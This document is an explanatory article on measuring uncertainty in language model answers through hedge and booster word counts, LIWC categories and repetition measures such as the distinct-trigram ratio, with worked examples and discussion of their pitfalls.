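# Hedging Words and Other Surface Text Features as Measures of Uncertainty in Language Model Outputs

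## What a count of uncertain words can stand for

A language model can word a guess and a well-known fact in the same even tone, so users and researchers want to estimate how uncertain a given answer is. Some estimates use only the words of the answer. A researcher counts hedges, such as "might", "probably" and "I think", or measures how often the text repeats itself, and treats the result as an estimate of uncertainty. These quantities are called surface features because a fixed rule computes them from the visible words, without a trained model. The most familiar is the hedging rate, usually given as the number of hedges per 100 or 1,000 words.

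### Hedges, boosters and epistemic modality

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think", and a booster is one that strengthens it, such as "certainly" or "I am sure that". Both are forms of epistemic modality, the grammar and vocabulary that mark how sure a speaker is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models put uncertainty into words, lists English forms such as modal verbs ("might", "must"), adverbs ("probably", "certainly"), verbs such as "think" and "believe", and longer combinations like "a slight yet plausible chance". Numbers can also express uncertainty ("a 40% chance"), but a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases to count, will usually miss them.

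People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is softer than "You misunderstood this paragraph", so a speaker who is sure may still choose it out of politeness. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that speakers hedge more when addressing someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher, and when the consequences are serious. Academics hedge partly to protect themselves in case someone later overturns their claims. *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (1998) used 56 research papers from eight disciplines and interviews with expert informants to study how academics modify their statements and what purposes this serves. Language models learned from text of all these kinds, so a hedge in their output may come from politeness or genre as easily as from doubt.

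### From Lakoff to hedge detection

The linguist George Lakoff, who gave hedges their name, used the term for words that change how true a sentence is, not for words that express doubt. *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) starts from experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank birds by how birdlike they were. People ranked robins above chickens, and chickens above penguins. Lakoff argued that if category membership is a matter of degree, then so is the truth of "a penguin is a bird". He described these degrees with fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Hedges shift this value, and he called them "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". For example, "a chicken is sort of a bird" is true or close to it. "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird, and "a cow is sort of a bird" is false because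 a cow is not a bird at all.

Lakoff's list of some sixty hedges includes "sort of", "roughly", "very" and "strictly speaking", but not "probably", "perhaps" or "might". He mentions hedged assertions only among the open questions near the end, where he credits Robin Lakoff with the observation that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is one. Later use of the term "hedge" developed from this sense and largely dropped the earlier concern with how far something counts as, say, a bird. The older sense still causes problems for anyone building a lexicon of uncertain words, because "roughly" looks like an obvious entry. Yet a speaker who says that Canberra has roughly half a million inhabitants may be entirely sure of that approximate figure.

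Computational linguists took up hedges because a program that collects facts from biomedical papers must not record "protein A may bind protein B" as an established interaction. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the early attempts. In 2004, Light and colleagues used a hand-made list to find speculative sentences in medical abstracts. In 2007, Medlock and Briscoe trained a classifier on single words. The 2008 BioScope collection contains biomedical texts in which annotators marked every hedge and the part of the sentence it applies to.

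The shared task was an open competition with 23 teams. Its main exercise was to decide whether each sentence in a text contained at least one expression of uncertainty. One set of sentences came from biology articles and another from Wikipedia, where the targets were "weasel words", vague attributions such as "some people claim". Two linguists annotated each sentence, and a chief annotator settled their disagreements. The organisers scored systems from 0 to 100 by F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that were uncertain) and recall (the share of uncertain sentences that were flagged). The best score was 86.4 on biology and 60.2 on Wikipedia, where the winning system missed nearly half of the uncertain sentences (recall was 51.7). A harder exercise also required systems to mark the exact boundaries of the text each hedge applied to, and the best score there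 was 57.3.

The annotation rules explain some of the gap. In the biology articles, annotators could mark even "or" as a hedge. In Wikipedia, they could mark "clearly" and "obviously" as weasel words, although both are boosters by the definition above. Some hedges exist only as whole phrases. For example, a scan that "raises the question of cystitis" leaves the diagnosis open, but neither "raises" nor "question" does so alone. Neural networks later improved on the Wikipedia result. *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports a score of 70.24, compared with a previous best of 67.52. Even these systems, trained on some ten thousand labelled sentences of the same kind as the test, often disagree with the annotators, so there is little reason to expect a fixed list that ignores context to do better.

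### Expressed uncertainty, internal confidence, correctness

The annotators in 2010 judged how a sentence presents its claim, not whether the claim was true or how sure its author privately was. Researchers have used counts of uncertain words to assess all three in language models, but a count that works well for one may be useless for another.

Expressed uncertainty is how uncertain a text sounds to a reader. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define the opposite quantity, a statement's decisiveness, as the probability that someone would assign to the statement being true, judging only from the response.

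Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model gives to its own words, from its hidden states (the numbers the network computes on the way to an output), or from its agreement with itself when asked again. Yona and colleagues took the last route. They drew 20 further answers to the same question and computed

confidence = 1 − (number of further answers that contradict the original) / 20.

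If a model says that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 15 of 20 further answers give the same year, its confidence in 1961 is 0.75.

Correctness is whether the answer is right, and only the facts can settle it.

The answer "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra" is hedged and correct, while "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is unhedged and wrong. A hedge count measures expressed uncertainty well here, because a reader will take the first answer as tentative and the second as firm. But if the count is used to predict correctness, it ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

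The two sentences are not enough to determine a model's internal confidence, which requires sampling more answers from the model. Suppose the model that wrote "probably Canberra" gives 20 further answers. If all 20 name Canberra, its confidence is 1 and the hedge was unnecessary. If 11 name Canberra and 9 name Sydney, its confidence is 0.55 and "probably" was about right. The plain wording of the Sydney answer may or may not match the model's confidence either. If the model names Sydney all 20 times, the wording matches its confidence perfectly but still misleads the reader, because the answer is wrong.

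Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built both kinds of mismatch into a quiz game about obscure capitals. An AI helper gave answers such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", which is wrong, or "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila", which is right. Players chose between relying on the helper and looking the answer up. Five overconfident errors among the first 20 questions lowered players' scores, and the scores stayed lower in the remaining 30 rounds, when the helper's wording was trustworthy again. The groups were small, with 25 people recruited for each setting. In a separate test, participants saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. A hedge count of zero is therefore not neutral, because these participants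 took unhedged answers as confident.

Wording carried some information about correctness in nine models from 2023. Zhou and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or doubt. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges were right 32% of the time. Blind guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Readers can check a study's claim that hedging tracks uncertainty only if the study specifies what hedging is supposed to measure, because each target requires different evidence. Claims about expressed uncertainty require human readers, claims about internal confidence require repeated samples, probabilities or hidden states, and claims about correctness require an answer key.

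### Why count words at all

The appeal of surface features is mostly practical. They can be measured from a single output, whereas the sampling method of Yona and colleagues needs 20 extra answers per question, plus a second language model to extract the claim from each and decide which claims contradict the original. Surface features also don't require token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each word or word fragment it writes, which the companies that sell access to models do not always release. Measuring them takes almost no computation, and a count works on old transcripts, including those of a model that nobody can run any more.

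Word counts are also easy to inspect. If a hedging rate looks odd, anyone can check the matched words and find, for example, that "may" referred to the month. Zhou and colleagues sent 125,244 queries to their models and sorted the responses with word patterns. They note that a trained classifier is a possible next step, but would be less transparent and interpretable. With word counts, however, somebody has to choose the words, whether by reading outputs or by adopting a published list or the dictionaries of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates what share of a text's words falls in each of its categories). Every hedge on the list then gets the same weight unless the researcher assigns different ones, even though studies cited by Ulmer and colleagues found that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

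The main automatic alternative to counting words is the embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model uses to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. For example, "I'm not sure" and "it's hard to say" share no words, so a lexicon containing only the first will miss the second, but a good embedding places them near each other. The individual numbers have no labels, so a researcher usually trains a further classifier on examples that people have marked as certain or uncertain, or as right or wrong, to learn which regions of the space correspond to each label. Embeddings can represent single words, sentences or whole answers. Katerenchuk and Levitan tried seven sets of word embeddings, with 100 to 300 numbers per word, in the same network for detecting hedged sentences, and F-scores on their development data ranged from 55.74 to 63.57. Embeddings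 can catch wording that is missing from a lexicon, but the method needs labelled examples and a trained model, and it doesn't produce matched words that a researcher can inspect.

### Ranking and calibration

To compare a hedging rate with an embedding classifier or another predictor of correctness, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

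Suppose a model has given four answers, and a lower hedging rate counts as more confident. The two correct answers have hedging rates of 0 and 2, the two wrong ones 1 and 4. Each correct answer pairs with each wrong one, which makes four pairs:

| Correct answer's rate | Wrong answer's rate | Ranked rightly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 4 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75.

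AUROC counts a tied pair as half, which matters a great deal for hedges because many short answers contain none. For the crudest feature, whether an answer contains any hedge at all, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers with a hedge and the share of correct answers with one. If 10% of wrong answers and no correct answers contain a hedge, AUROC is only 0.55, even though every hedged answer is wrong. A low AUROC can therefore mean that hedges are unreliable signs of error or only that they are rare, so a study should also report how often they occur.

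AUROC measures only how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, while calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, a calibrated model should be right on 45 of every 100 answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.45. A score can rank answers well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well. Suppose a model is right half the time and gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, but it is poorly calibrated because the answers at 80% are never right. If the same model gives 50% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied.

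A hedging rate, such as two hedges per 100 words, must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. To do this, a researcher must collect answers already marked right or wrong, tabulate the share that is right at each hedging rate, and use that table for new answers. The table applies only to the model and kind of question it came from, so a more verbose model, or medical questions instead of trivia, requires a new one.

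## Choosing a word list and computing a hedging rate

Anyone who computes a hedging rate has to settle which words count as hedges, what counts as an occurrence of one, and how to turn the occurrences into a number. Small differences at any of these steps can change the result a good deal. Take this invented answer of 17 words:

> The drug may help, but it is not clearly better than placebo. It could possibly cause harm.

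Two lists published in 2026 both give it three hedges, or 17.6 per 100 words. Both lists include "may" and "possibly", but the third hedge is "could" on one list and "but" on the other.

### Two published lists

The narrower list comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). Four models judged 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and explained each verdict in a paragraph. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva wanted to know whether retelling a dispute differently changed how sure the explanations sounded, so they chose 12 hedges that express doubt about whether something is true.

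The broader list comes from *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model that had correctly answered a multiple-choice exam question would switch answers after seeing an argument for a wrong option. Its 25 hedges cover "uncertainty, qualification, or softening of a claim", a much broader category than doubt.

| Kind of word | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Nikeghbal and colleagues |
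|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | may, might, could | may, might, could be |
| Modal adverbs | perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely | perhaps, possibly, arguably |
| Evidential verbs | seem\*, appear\* | none |
| First-person phrases | none | none |
| Statements of doubt | unclear, uncertain | unclear, uncertain, debatable, it could be argued |
| Contrast | none | but, yet, though, although, even though, while, however, despite, nevertheless, nonetheless, that said, on the other hand |
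| Concession | none | granted, admittedly, to be fair |
| Boosters (counted separately) | clearly, obviously, certainly, definitely, undoubtedly, absolutely, unquestionably | the same seven, plus therefore, thus, hence, consequently, evidently, without doubt, must be, is right, is correct, it is clear, it is obvious |

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "seem\*" covers "seems" and "seemed".

Modal verbs are the obvious place to start, but they don't always express uncertainty. "May" can give permission, as in "you may leave early". "Could" is a bigger problem in a collection of moral verdicts, because "you could have told her sooner" is a reproach and expresses no doubt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out "would" and "should" because these express hypotheticals and obligations, but the same objection applies to many uses of "could", which they kept. The broad list includes "could" only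 in the phrase "could be", which avoids counting the reproach but also misses "could possibly cause harm" in the example.

Adverbs such as "perhaps", "possibly" and "probably" are safer because they have few other uses, but the broad list omits "probably" and "likely". Under that list, "It is probably Canberra" contains no hedges, while "Canberra is smaller than Sydney, but it is the capital" contains one. Using these counts to rank the two answers by doubt would put them in the wrong order.

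Writers use evidential verbs such as "seem" to say how things look without asserting that they are so. "This seems reasonable" is therefore a weaker claim than "this is reasonable", but only a hedging rate computed with the narrow list reflects the difference.

Neither list has "I think", "I'm not sure" or "I don't know". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their method only partly captures phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". One-paragraph verdicts may contain few of these phrases, but conversational answers can be full of them, so anyone who uses either list for a chatbot will need to add some. Counting first-person phrases also introduces errors. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) uses a rule-based program to mark hedges, including "I think", in online arguments. In a comment praising baseball and football, the program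 marks "don't know" as a hedge, although the writer is saying that they don't know where they would be without these sports and has no doubt about the value of sport.

The lists differ most in words of contrast and concession, which make up 15 of the 25 entries on the broad list. The prompts that Nikeghbal and colleagues used help explain why. When they had models write arguments for the wrong options, they banned "however", "but", "although" and "similar hedges" because they wanted arguments without any qualification. A study of whether models stick to an answer can reasonably use these words to record how far a reply considers the other side, but they are a much less convincing measure of doubt. For example, "but" counts as a hedge in "B is tempting, but C fits the definition", where it helps explain why B is wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded "however", "although" and "while" because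 these words organise a text and don't indicate how sure the writer is.

The booster lists differ in a similar way. "Therefore" and "thus" mark a step in an argument, so a model that sets out its reasoning will score as more confident than one that gives the same conclusion without reasoning. "Is correct" is a risky entry for multiple-choice questions because a model may write "option C is correct" just to report its choice.

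### Checking candidate words

The best way to decide whether a word belongs on a list is to read actual occurrences of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges because they sound like qualified approval. The words were frequent, at 0.16 to 0.43 occurrences per 100 words in about 15 million words of explanations. They read 200 random occurrences and found that about two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "it's reasonable to feel upset". None was a hedge, so they dropped all three words.

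A random sample of 200 occurrences of the words that van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out contained no hedges. The true share of hedges is therefore very likely below 1.5%, and excluding these words was sound for these texts. But the check does not measure the error rate for the words they kept, including "could", and they warn that their exclusions may not suit other subjects. Anyone who adopts the list should draw a similar sample for each word on it, from the outputs they plan to score, and read enough of the surrounding sentence to tell whether the word is a hedge. Some researchers go further and build a separate dictionary for each model.

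### LIWC

Researchers who use LIWC don't have to choose the words themselves, because each of its categories is a ready-made list of words and word beginnings. A score of 2 for the tentative category means that two in every 100 words were on the tentative list, so the score is a rate per 100 words, like a hedging rate. An entry with an asterisk matches every word that starts with the letters before the asterisk, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva copied this convention for "seem\*" and "appear\*".

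In the 2022 version, LIWC-22, the tentative category is closest to hedges and includes words like "maybe" and "perhaps", while the certitude category is closest to boosters and includes words like "actually". Absolute words such as "always" and "never" are in a separate category, all-or-none. The 2015 version, from which van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew inspiration, had a category called certainty, so studies that report "LIWC certainty" should name the version.

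*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes LIWC-22 as a validated lexicon and cites research in which people's word choices reflected their personalities. This evidence about human writers does not establish that a language model is unsure when it writes "perhaps", or even that readers will think it is.

Zhao and colleagues did run LIWC-22 on model text, in 27,803 records of 80 models working through tasks such as software repair and web research. They put each category through three tests:

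- Do two random halves of a model's records for the same task give similar scores? They required a corrected correlation of at least 0.7.
- Do the differences between models carry over from one task to another? Here the minimum correlation was 0.3.
- Do models differ enough? At least 10% of the variation had to lie between models, after an adjustment for the task and for the software that ran the model.

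Certitude passed all three, with 0.93, 0.60 and 21%. Tentative is not among the 48 categories and summary scores, out of 107, that passed.

The tests check for stable habits of a model, such as frequent use of certain words. A good measure of doubt about individual answers might fail them, because doubt should vary with the difficulty of the task. The tentative category's failure therefore doesn't count against it as a measure of uncertainty. Certitude's success is partly a drawback, because if a fifth of the variation in certitude comes from which model is writing, a cut-off chosen on one model will misclassify answers from another. Which model is writing explains even more of the variation in use of the word "I" (32%), so a lexicon full of first-person phrases may measure a model's conversational style as well as its uncertainty.

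The wording of the question also affects LIWC scores. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' explanations when the same questions were asked in Standard American English and in African American English. LIWC counted more tentative words and fewer words of certainty per 1,000 words in the responses to African American English. The models were also less accurate on those prompts. GPT-4's accuracy on humanities questions, for example, fell from 80.4% to 68.7%, and its answers varied more when the researchers repeated a question. The extra tentative words could reflect real doubt, a change of style or both, and LIWC scores alone cannot distinguish between them.

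### Matching the words

A list needs a rule for what counts as a match. The simplest is to search for each entry as a string of letters, even inside other words. Nikeghbal and colleagues describe their method as case-insensitive substring matching, which, taken literally, means this. A literal search with the broad list finds three false hedges in "I thought the contribution was worthwhile": "though" in "thought", "but" in "contribution" and "while" in "worthwhile". It would also find the booster "thus" in "enthusiasm".

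Substring matching can also miss phrases the researcher wanted to catch. The same study lists phrases that show a model standing by its answer, including "however i". This matches "however it", which doesn't show that, but misses "However, I still believe" because of the comma.

Word boundaries solve most of these problems. In a regular expression (a text-search pattern), `\bmay\b` matches "may" only where no letter or digit touches it on either side, so it ignores "dismay" and "maybe". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva match this way, but their pattern for "appear\*" still matches any word that starts with those letters. If an explanation criticises rude remarks about someone's appearance, the word "appearance" counts as a hedge. Listing "appear", "appears", "appeared" and "appearing" separately is safer.

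Phrases create a further problem when one entry contains another. Consider "It could be argued that the drug works, although the trial was small." A literal search with the broad list finds four hedges ("it could be argued", "could be", "although" and "though"), while a reader would find two. The usual remedy is to match the longest entries first and exclude matched text from later matches. In many programming languages, a pattern with several alternatives accepts the first one that fits rather than the longest, so the programmer has to sort the list from longest to shortest beforehand. Word boundaries alone would prevent "though" from matching inside "although", but "could be" would still be counted in addition to "it could be argued".

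#### Negation

The example contains "not clearly better", where "clearly" should not count as a booster. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discard a match if "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" is among the three words before it. This removes "clearly" but keeps the three hedges, which have no negation in front of them. The rule ignores negations after a match, which is right for modal verbs, since "may not help" is as tentative as "may help".

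However, a fixed window does not account for grammar. In "The drug does not work and may cause harm", "not" is one of the three words before "may", so the rule wrongly excludes the hedge. A shorter window would count it but miss the negation in "not at all clearly". A program that splits text at spaces will also treat "isn't" as one word, so it must check for "n't" at the end of words.

Even when the rule works as intended, discarding the match may not be enough, because "not clearly better" indicates weak evidence, much as a hedge does. The word list could include "not clearly", "not certain" and "not sure" as hedges. The example would then have four hedges, and its rate would rise from 17.6 to 23.5 per 100 words.

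#### Quotations, code and reasoning

A model that repeats the user's question will also repeat any hedges in it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not try to exclude quoted text, because their one-paragraph explanations contained few quotations and inspection suggested that these made little difference. That would be a poor assumption for summaries or for answers that quote documents at length. They did remove the verdict label from the start of each explanation so that it could not affect the counts.

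Code and other machine-readable text distort the hedging rate mainly by inflating the word count. If an answer has 100 words of prose with two hedges, its rate is 2 per 100 words. Adding 100 "words" of code lowers the rate to 1, though the prose is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues therefore stripped out code blocks, web links, file paths, markup tags and long numbers before running LIWC. They also dropped lines that were mostly symbols, such as those in tables, and then kept only records with at least 50 words of prose.

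Some models write out their reasoning before the answer, and a comparison of hedging rates is unfair if it counts this text for some models but not for others. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, had groups of models discuss short thematic labels for online comments and scored how confident each contribution sounded. DeepSeek scored as the most inclined to hedge, but they had deliberately left its reasoning in the text and note that this may partly explain the result. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that hedging fell by about a third between the reasoning and the final explanation for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, but by only 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

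### From matches to a score

The basic formula is

hedging rate = 100 × hedges / words.

Some studies report the rate per word rather than per 100 words, so 1.5 becomes 0.015. Parfenova and colleagues divide by tokens, which can mean words, words and punctuation marks, or the word fragments that a model processes. A text usually has more tokens than words, so per-token rates are usually lower and are not comparable with per-word rates.

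The rate is one of several possible scores. The table below applies five of them, using the narrow list, to the 17-word example and to a longer answer that opens with the same two sentences and adds ten more. The ten added sentences total 183 words and contain no hedges or boosters.

| Score | 17 words, 2 sentences | 200 words, 12 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Any hedge present? | yes | yes |
| Number of hedges | 3 | 3 |
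| Hedges per 100 words | 17.6 | 1.5 |
| Share of sentences with a hedge | 100% | 17% |
| Hedges minus boosters, per 100 words | 17.6 | 1.5 |

Recording only whether an answer contains a hedge works best when answers are short. "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra" has one hedge in seven words, and reporting a rate of 14.3 per 100 words adds nothing useful. This score is not useful for long answers, because almost all of them contain a hedge such as "may". If each word a model writes has a 2% chance of being a hedge, 29% of its 17-word answers and nearly all of its 500-word answers will contain at least one, even though the hedging rate is the same.

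The raw count also grows with length. At the same 2% rate, it would average 0.34 for the short answers and 10 for the long ones. If a model writes more when a question is hard, the raw count will reflect both hedging and verbosity. A researcher who finds that the raw count predicts errors should check whether the number of words predicts them just as well.

Dividing by length removes this effect but introduces the opposite one. In the table, the rate falls from 17.6 to 1.5 because the longer answer also covers other topics, perhaps the drug's dosage or history. A reader who wants to know whether the drug works would be no more certain after reading it. A hedge applies to a particular claim, but a rate spreads it over the whole text. The rate can also be misleading in the other direction, since an answer may state a wrong fact flatly and then hedge a side issue. When a question has a single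 answer, it can make sense to score only the sentence that states it, although a person or another program then has to find that sentence.

The hedging rate can be computed as the share of sentences that contain at least one hedge. Each sentence counts once, so "could possibly" counts the same as "could". This also matches the 2010 shared task, in which annotators labelled the data sentence by sentence. However, long sentences have more chances to contain a hedge, so a model that writes in short bullet points will look more confident than one that puts the same content into a few long sentences. It can also be hard to determine where sentences end in headings and lists.

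#### Subtracting boosters

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva combine hedges and boosters into one score, which they call net stance:

net stance = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words.

They subtract hedges from boosters, so a higher score means a more confident text. The example scores −17.6, the table's figure with the sign reversed. Without the negation rule, "clearly" would count as a booster and the score would be −11.8. Parfenova and colleagues divide the same difference by the number of tokens, and count "must" as a booster and "seems" as a hedge. They caution that the score only approximates how assertive the language reads and does not measure true certainty.

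Subtracting one rate from the other gives a convenient single number, but it assumes that one "clearly" cancels one "perhaps". An answer with three of each scores 0, the same as an answer with none, although the first may express confidence about some points and doubt about others. Neither study shows that readers weigh the words this way. It is better to record the two rates separately and combine them later if that proves useful, because they can't be recovered from the difference.

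#### Comparing with a baseline

Hedging varies so much between models and subjects that a change is often easier to interpret than a level. For each model, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtracted the net stance of its explanation of the original dispute from that of its explanation of the retold version. Because both explanations come from the same model and concern the same dispute, differences between models or disputes can't account for the change. They found that retelling a dispute in the third person led to fewer hedges and more boosters.

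This requires a second output for every item. A method that takes less computation is to subtract the model's average hedging rate over many answers to similar questions. This removes the effect of the model's general tendency to hedge, but not the effect of an unusual topic.

### Rates from short texts

In a 17-word answer, each hedge adds 5.9 to the rate per 100 words. A single hedge therefore puts the answer above the average of 3.91 for QwQ-32B, which hedged the most of the three models whose reasoning van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined.

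The example shows how unstable this makes the score. Deleting "possibly" lowers the narrow list's rate to 12.5 (two hedges in 16 words). Changing "may" to "can" in the original lowers it to 11.8, even though the meaning hardly changes. Replacing ", but" in the original with a semicolon moves the two lists' rates in opposite directions, although the answer expresses the same doubts. The broad list's rate falls to 12.5 because it matches only two hedges in 16 words, while the narrow list's rate rises slightly to 18.8 because it still matches three.

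Chance has a similar effect across a set of answers. If 2% of a model's words are hedges, 71% of its 17-word answers will have a rate of 0, and the rest will have a rate of 5.9 or more. Among 500-word answers, nearly three-quarters will have a rate between 1.4 and 2.6. The most and least hedged answers in a mixed collection will therefore tend to be short, regardless of how confident the model is in them.

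One option is to exclude short texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded explanations with fewer than 20 words, which would have ruled out the example, and Zhao and colleagues set a minimum of 50. With these minimums, a single hedge can add at most 5 and 2 hedges per 100 words, respectively, to a text's rate. A limit of 20 words would remove few one-paragraph explanations but most answers to trivia questions. If the short answers are right more often than the long ones, the remaining sample will no longer represent the model.

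Another option is to pull the hedging rates of short texts towards the average by adding, say, 100 imaginary words to every answer, with hedges at the average rate for the collection. If that average is 2 per 100 words, the example becomes 5 hedges in 117 words, or 4.3 per 100, and deleting "possibly" lowers it only to 3.4. The rate for a 500-word answer barely changes. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, so it is worth trying several values on some answers set aside before scoring the rest. If nearly all the answers are only a sentence or two long, there is too little data to justify this adjustment, and it is better to score each answer by whether it contains any hedges.

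## Distinct-trigram ratio and other measures of repetition and variety

Measures of repetition and variety compare a text with itself, so they aren't limited to a list of words chosen in advance, as a lexicon is. If a model writes "let me check" three times in a row, a program can detect the repetition without using the phrase's meaning. But because these measures ignore meaning, they can't distinguish repetition caused by doubt from repetition with any other cause.

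### Definitions

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so a trigram is a sequence of three. The distinct-trigram ratio is

distinct-trigram ratio = number of different trigrams / number of all trigrams.

The text "let me check let me check let me check the sum" has 11 words and therefore 9 trigrams, since a trigram can start at any word except the last two.

| Trigram | Occurrences |
|---|---|
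| let me check | 3 |
| me check let | 2 |
| check let me | 2 |
| me check the | 1 |
| check the sum | 1 |

Five of the nine are different, so the ratio is 5/9, or 0.56. The sentence "I am not sure whether the answer is seven or eight" also has 11 words and 9 trigrams, but no trigram repeats, so it scores 1.0, the maximum. This second sentence states a doubt, while the first may reflect only a habit of double-checking. Anyone who treats a low ratio as a sign of uncertainty will therefore wrongly rank the first as more uncertain.

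Unlike the distinct ratio, an n-gram repetition rate is higher for more repetitive text, but it can be calculated with at least three formulas. One is 1 minus the distinct ratio, which gives 0.44 for the first text. Another is the share of all trigrams, counting every occurrence, that appear more than once, which gives 7/9, or 0.78. A third is the share of different trigrams that appear more than once, which gives 3/5, or 0.60. A study that reports a repetition rate should state which formula it used. The results also depend on sequence length. With five-word sequences, the distinct ratio of the same text rises from 0.56 to 0.71, because a repeat has to match five words in a row instead of three.

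The type-token ratio applies the same idea to single words. It is the number of different words (types) divided by the number of all words (tokens). The ratio is 5/11, or 0.45, for the first text and 1.0 for the second. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) computes the ratio in a window of fixed size, moves the window along by one word at a time, and averages the results. With a window of six words, the first text has six windows. The first four contain three different words each, the fifth contains four and the last contains five, so the average ratio is 0.58. Studies use windows of 100 words or more.

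### From dull chatbots to single answers

Researchers first counted different n-grams in generated text to measure how dull a chatbot's replies were. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) describe a model trained on film subtitles that ranked "I don't know" as the top reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?". They measured variety with distinct-1 and distinct-2, the number of different words and of different two-word sequences, each divided by the total number of words generated. On Twitter conversations, a method that preferred replies specific to the message raised distinct-2 from a standard model's 0.107 to 0.270. The distinct-trigram ratio extends the idea to three-word sequences.

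However, these scores describe a whole collection of replies. A single "I don't know" contains no repetition, and only a system that gives it many times gets a low score. The standard model's distinct-1 was 0.023, whereas the lowest possible score for a single 20-word reply is 0.05, when one word is repeated 20 times. A distinct-trigram ratio computed within one answer measures repetition inside that answer, so evidence about one kind of score doesn't apply to the other.

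Li and colleagues also divided the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of words rather than the total number of n-grams. With trigrams, this method gives "I am not sure whether the answer is seven or eight" a score of 9/11, or 0.82, although the sentence contains no repetition. Dividing by words lowers the score substantially in short texts and negligibly in long ones.

Li and colleagues attribute these chatbots' dull replies at least partly to how common such replies are in conversation data. In their subtitle data, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know", so it was a safe reply to almost anything. Uncertainty was therefore probably not the cause, even though low variety and "I don't know" occurred together.

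### Why repetition might go with uncertainty

A link between repetition and uncertainty is most plausible in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. A model that is stuck may restart a derivation, check the same sum again or fall into a loop, all of which produce repeated sequences. *TrigReason* (2026) gives some indirect support. It compiled a list of hesitation phrases from 960 traces that two small models wrote on competition mathematics problems. A larger model picked out the steps that showed hesitation or stagnation, and the researchers counted the most frequent n-grams and kept by hand those that consistently conveyed hesitation in context. Hesitant passages therefore seem to share stock phrases, but because the search began with hesitant passages, it doesn't show how often confident passages repeat themselves. The fact that researchers had to select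 phrases by hand also suggests that many of the frequent sequences had nothing to do with hesitation, and a distinct-trigram ratio counts all of them.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) uses a count of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" as a simple estimate of uncertainty, and gives examples of its errors. "Alternatively" may only introduce an equivalent derivation, and a model can revise its reasoning by writing "This result violates the constraint", which contains none of the listed phrases. The distinct-trigram ratio has both problems. A second derivation will reuse many sequences from the first and so lower the ratio, even though agreement between the two is, if anything, a reason for more confidence. The ratio also fails to detect a revision made in new words, because it stays high.

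Repetition also has causes unrelated to the model's reasoning, such as formatting. If every item in a list begins with "The main advantage of this option is", the ratio falls with each item. Tables also lower the ratio when many cells hold the same few words.

Mathematical notation can raise or lower the ratio, depending on how the program splits the text. For example, a model might try values in order and write "n = 2 fails, n = 3 fails, n = 4 fails, n = 5 works". If the program drops the symbols and keeps the numbers, all ten trigrams are different and the ratio is 1.0. If it drops the numbers too, the text becomes "n fails n fails n fails n works" and the ratio is 0.5. Both ratios come from the same output, so the difference between them doesn't reflect a difference in the model's confidence.

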